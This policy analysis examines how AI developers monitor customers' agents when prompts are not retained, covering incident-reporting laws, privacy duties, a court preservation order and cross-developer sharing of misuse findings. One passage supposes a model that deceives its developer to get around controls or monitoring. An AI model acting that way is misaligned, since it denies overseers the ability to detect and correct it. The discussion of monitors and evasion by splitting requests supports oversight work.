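Customers could produce some of the missing figures. With the developer's permission, a group of banks could stage 60 attacks on their own test systems, spread each one over several sessions, and count how many the monitor detected. If it detected 45, its detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The banks could publish the result without revealing any real conversations. To measure false alarms, they could count how many alerts from a month of ordinary work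 came from harmless activity.

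## Legal duties and the sharing of findings between companies

Even if only its customers keep the prompts and responses, a developer may have to tell a government when a customer's agent causes serious harm. The European Union, California and New York have each written reporting rules for the most capable AI models. None requires a developer to store every conversation, but a developer can report an incident only if it learns of it.

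### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced models on the European market. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The relevant part is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its drafters expected to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

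Signatories promise to "conduct appropriate post-market monitoring", which means gathering information about a model after its release. The Code lists eleven example methods, including privacy-preserving logging of the model's inputs and outputs, user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of known malware. Signatories must consider the list but don't have to use every method, so a developer can offer zero data retention (ZDR) and still comply. The duty is firmer for a developer's own products. A developer that sells an agent running on its own model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, must monitor the model in that agent.

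Serious incidents are harder to handle without a transcript. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The report covers matters such as the dates, victims and chain of events, "to the best of their knowledge", and a developer can state that it lacks some of this information. The final report, due within 60 days after the incident is over, must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's output. A developer with no transcript would have to get those inputs from the customer, who may have deleted them or may be responsible for the incident.

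The Code warns that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer hears of it, and concludes that developers need to document relevant information beforehand. This is the Code's best support for storing text, but it doesn't specify who should store the text. The customer's own storage could be enough if the customer cooperates. Once a developer has gathered information about an incident, it must keep the documentation for at least five years, about 60 times as long as OpenAI or Anthropic ordinarily keeps API text.

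### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a company that trains a frontier model to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

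The definition leaves out most of the misuse in developers' threat reports. It covers deaths and injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over one. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign probably wouldn't have qualified. In Europe, a similar attack could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline.

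A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can cause a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If the evidence were in the conversations of a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), the developer might never discover it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation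 and $3 million for each later one.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a customer's agent causes an incident that meets all three definitions. The customer receives an alert the next day and tells nobody. The developer learns of the incident and its model's part in it from a newspaper on 20 March.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, for a cyberattack | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 25 March |
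| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 4 April |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | 23 March |

The 19 days before the newspaper story don't count under any of the rules, so a developer that sees less may have less to report. Other provisions limit this advantage. Signatories of the EU Code must also look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news and social media. California and New York require large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, and New York can fine those that don't follow their published framework. But a developer could follow its framework and still miss an incident that only the customer's text would reveal.

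Customer-held monitoring makes it harder to say when a developer knows something. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's software may detect a pattern, but the alert goes to the customer and, as Help Net Security reports, nobody at Anthropic reads it. None of the three rules settles whether Anthropic is "aware" in that case. OpenAI's staff would receive the category and severity of an alert. That alone would probably not give OpenAI a reasonable belief that a catastrophe had occurred, but OpenAI would find it hard to justify not asking the customer about the alert.

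### Duties to keep less

Other laws give developers and their customers reason to store and share less. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and limits how long anyone may keep it. The GDPR doesn't forbid safety logs, and a developer can argue that it needs 30 days of text to find attacks that can't be detected from any single request. That argument would be weaker if EFS or OpenAI's Private Safety Processing were shown to find the same attacks while the customer kept the text.

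The GDPR also distinguishes between the company that decides why to use personal data, usually the API customer, and a company that handles the data on that customer's behalf, usually the developer. If the developer keeps the text to police its own service, it is arguably pursuing its own purpose and needs its own legal basis.

Some professions have stricter rules. Under the US health-privacy law HIPAA, a hospital that gives patients' records to a contractor generally needs an agreement that limits what the contractor can do with them. Anthropic's customers with such an agreement can use its most capable models only in certain configurations. Swiss banking law makes it a crime for a bank's employees or contractors to reveal client information without authority.

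Lawyers have to protect legal privilege, which normally prevents an opponent from demanding confidential communications between a lawyer and a client. Sharing those communications with an outsider can end that protection. Courts often make an exception for companies that help lawyers do their work, but an opponent could argue that the exception shouldn't apply if the AI developer's staff may read the communications for the developer's own purposes.

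Companies pass these duties on to one another through contracts. Customers told Anthropic that if they added another company to hold their data, they would have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. In the earlier insurance example, the claims firm might have promised insurers that no AI company would store their text. If the model's developer then required retention, the firm would have to renegotiate with every insurer or use a different model.

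### The order to keep everything

A court can order an AI developer to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly over claims that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. In May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, federal magistrate judge Ona T. Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang had refused a similar request in January.

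OpenAI (2025) objected that the reasoning behind the order made no sense for the API. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete their chats to hide it, but API customers couldn't selectively delete their standard logs, which expired after 30 days. Many of these customers, such as legal research services, also relied on OpenAI's retention terms when dealing with their own customers. The court still kept API text in the order.

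OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not affect ZDR traffic because the company never stored those prompts and responses, so it had nothing to preserve. A promise to delete text after 30 days gave much weaker protection, because a court could override it while the text still existed. Another court might order a developer to start recording ZDR traffic, though this one did not.

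The parties later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI still kept some data from April to September, which only a small, audited legal and security team could access. The April start is consistent with 30-day retention, since in mid-May OpenAI would still have had text from mid-April. By late September, it could have been holding about 166 days of API text instead of 30, more than five times as much for a thief to steal or another litigant to demand.

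OpenAI had to preserve ChatGPT users' logs and later to disclose some of them. In January 2026, a district judge upheld Wang's orders that OpenAI produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, out of the tens of billions it keeps, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million logs excluded those of API customers. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

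Deleting text carries a legal risk too. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A developer that never stored the text probably faces less legal risk than one that stored it and deleted it during a lawsuit.

### Confidentiality against monitoring

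Storing text creates a risk for people who have done nothing wrong. A court can demand the text, an employee can misuse it, and a thief who breaks into one developer could reach the records of thousands of businesses. Anthropic describes a theft of this kind at another company, in which suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

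Strict retention rules might also drive customers away. Willison, a software developer and blogger, argued that the preservation order put OpenAI at a "massive competitive disadvantage", because paying API customers could switch to providers that could still keep their retention promises. If customers instead ran a downloadable model on their own machines, no developer would be monitoring them.

The first reason to monitor agents is to protect the people they could harm. The ShinyHunters affiliates also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records, and stole millions of payment card records from a technology provider. The passengers and cardholders had no say in how Anthropic monitored its customers. Possible victims can't negotiate for monitoring the way a bank can negotiate for ZDR. Victims may also need stored logs to prove in court what an agent did.

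However, many of the people in the logs are also outsiders. The policyholder in the hail claim dealt only with an insurer, yet the developer receives details of the policy and the damaged roof. Concern for people who signed no contract therefore supports both sides, and the disagreement is over how much harm each approach prevents.

Suppose a developer's logs contain details of 10 million people, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thief takes them all. Storing the logs then exposes an average of 10,000 people a year. If the logs help the developer prevent one theft of a million records every ten years, they protect an average of 100,000 people a year, and storage is clearly worthwhile. If they help prevent one such theft every 200 years, they protect only 5,000 people a year, fewer than storage exposes. The calculation ignores how sensitive the records are, and preventing a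 deadly attack would count for much more than preventing a theft. But whether storage is worthwhile depends heavily on how much misuse a developer would miss without stored text, and no developer has published that figure.

There is little evidence that strict rules drive customers to unmonitored models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed course less than three months after imposing its 30-day rule, so many dissatisfied customers may have been able to get what they wanted by complaining rather than leaving. The customers Willison describes would be moving to other commercial providers, which can run their own safety checks. Offenders may be more willing to leave, as the biology platform did when it sent risky requests to more permissive models. Pushing them onto weaker models still has some value, but that value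 falls as those models improve.

The argument for confidentiality is the stronger one when a regulated bank uses a model internally. A developer has more reason to retain the text when it can't easily vet the customer and the model could help someone cause mass harm.

### Operations that use several models

Even a developer that stored everything would see only the requests sent to its own models. For example, Anthropic could not have searched the logs of the other company whose model helped run the fake dating apps.

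The earlier calculation about fourteen suspicious requests also applies when an offender splits them evenly between accounts with two developers. The developers can recover the lost evidence without showing each other any prompts. Each could report only that its seven requests multiply the odds by 128, and multiplying the two figures gives the same result as if one developer had received all fourteen.

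This works only if the two sets of evidence are independent and both accounts belong to the same person. The second condition is harder to check because an offender can use a different name, payment card and internet address with each developer. A shared internet address might link the accounts, but if it belongs to a relay, it could also link hundreds of strangers.

### What developers share

The main industry channel for sharing findings is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Developers outside the Forum, such as the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, would have to get warnings some other way.

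Developers also contact each other directly, as OpenAI did over the Kenyan influence campaign and Anthropic did over the biology platform. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves Anthropic to decide what to share and with whom.

Companies can also hold complementary evidence about the same operation, as Microsoft and Anthropic did about GTG-20006. A description of a group's methods can help even a developer that has never encountered that group. Anthropic reports that public hacking frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the software structure behind GTG-1002's attacks. If a framework sends recognisable instructions to whichever model it uses, several developers could look for those instructions with real-time classifiers, without storing any text.

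Technical traces such as malicious domains and file names are the easiest to share, because they usually reveal little about honest customers. Prompts and account details are harder to share, because a customer's contract may forbid it and the GDPR requires a legal basis for passing on personal data. Competitors that jointly decide whom to ban could also face complaints under competition law. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because if one developer wrongly reports an honest security tester, the tester might lose access to every major model.

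Under ZDR, a developer has less to share. It can pass on account details and classifier verdicts, but may be unable to explain how an attack worked. With EFS, the customer may be the only one who can.

Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act protects US banks from liability when they share suspicions of money laundering with each other, if they meet set conditions. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code give AI developers no comparable protection.

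Under these rules, developers mainly report to governments. California can pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, and New York can pass them to other government bodies. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, and neither has to warn other developers. California must produce an annual anonymised summary from 2027, and New York from 2028. These summaries could help developers improve their safeguards but would usually come too late to stop a campaign. A state office could connect two developers' reports of the same attack, but it will rarely receive any report of an attack because the reporting thresholds are high.

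### Whether customers must report

A customer is often the first to know that its agent has caused harm, especially if the customer receives the alerts. The EU Code requires signatories to tell customers, users and others how to report incidents, but doesn't oblige those people to report anything.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) mentions the separate duty for general-purpose models, but it covers only Article 73, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* (2025). An organisation that uses a high-risk system must promptly tell the system's provider about a serious incident (DLA Piper, 2025). That provider is often the company that built the product, not the developer of the model inside it. If a hospital's diagnostic agent runs on Claude, the hospital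 would report to the software firm that supplied the agent, and the firm would report to the authorities. Article 73 doesn't require either of them to tell Anthropic, even if the fault lies in Claude and could affect other hospitals.

The reporting duties in California and New York fall on frontier developers. Both states also accept reports from the public, so a customer could report an incident to the state without telling the developer.

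Developers could fill this gap by contractually requiring customers to report confirmed misuse and suspected model faults within a few days. Each report would give the type of incident, the time and the model version, but no prompts. Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentions no such duty. Dishonest customers would ignore the requirement, and even an honest one might fear that reporting an incident would lead to a lawsuit or loss of access. The EU Code recognises that a developer's incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a contract could give customers the same assurance.
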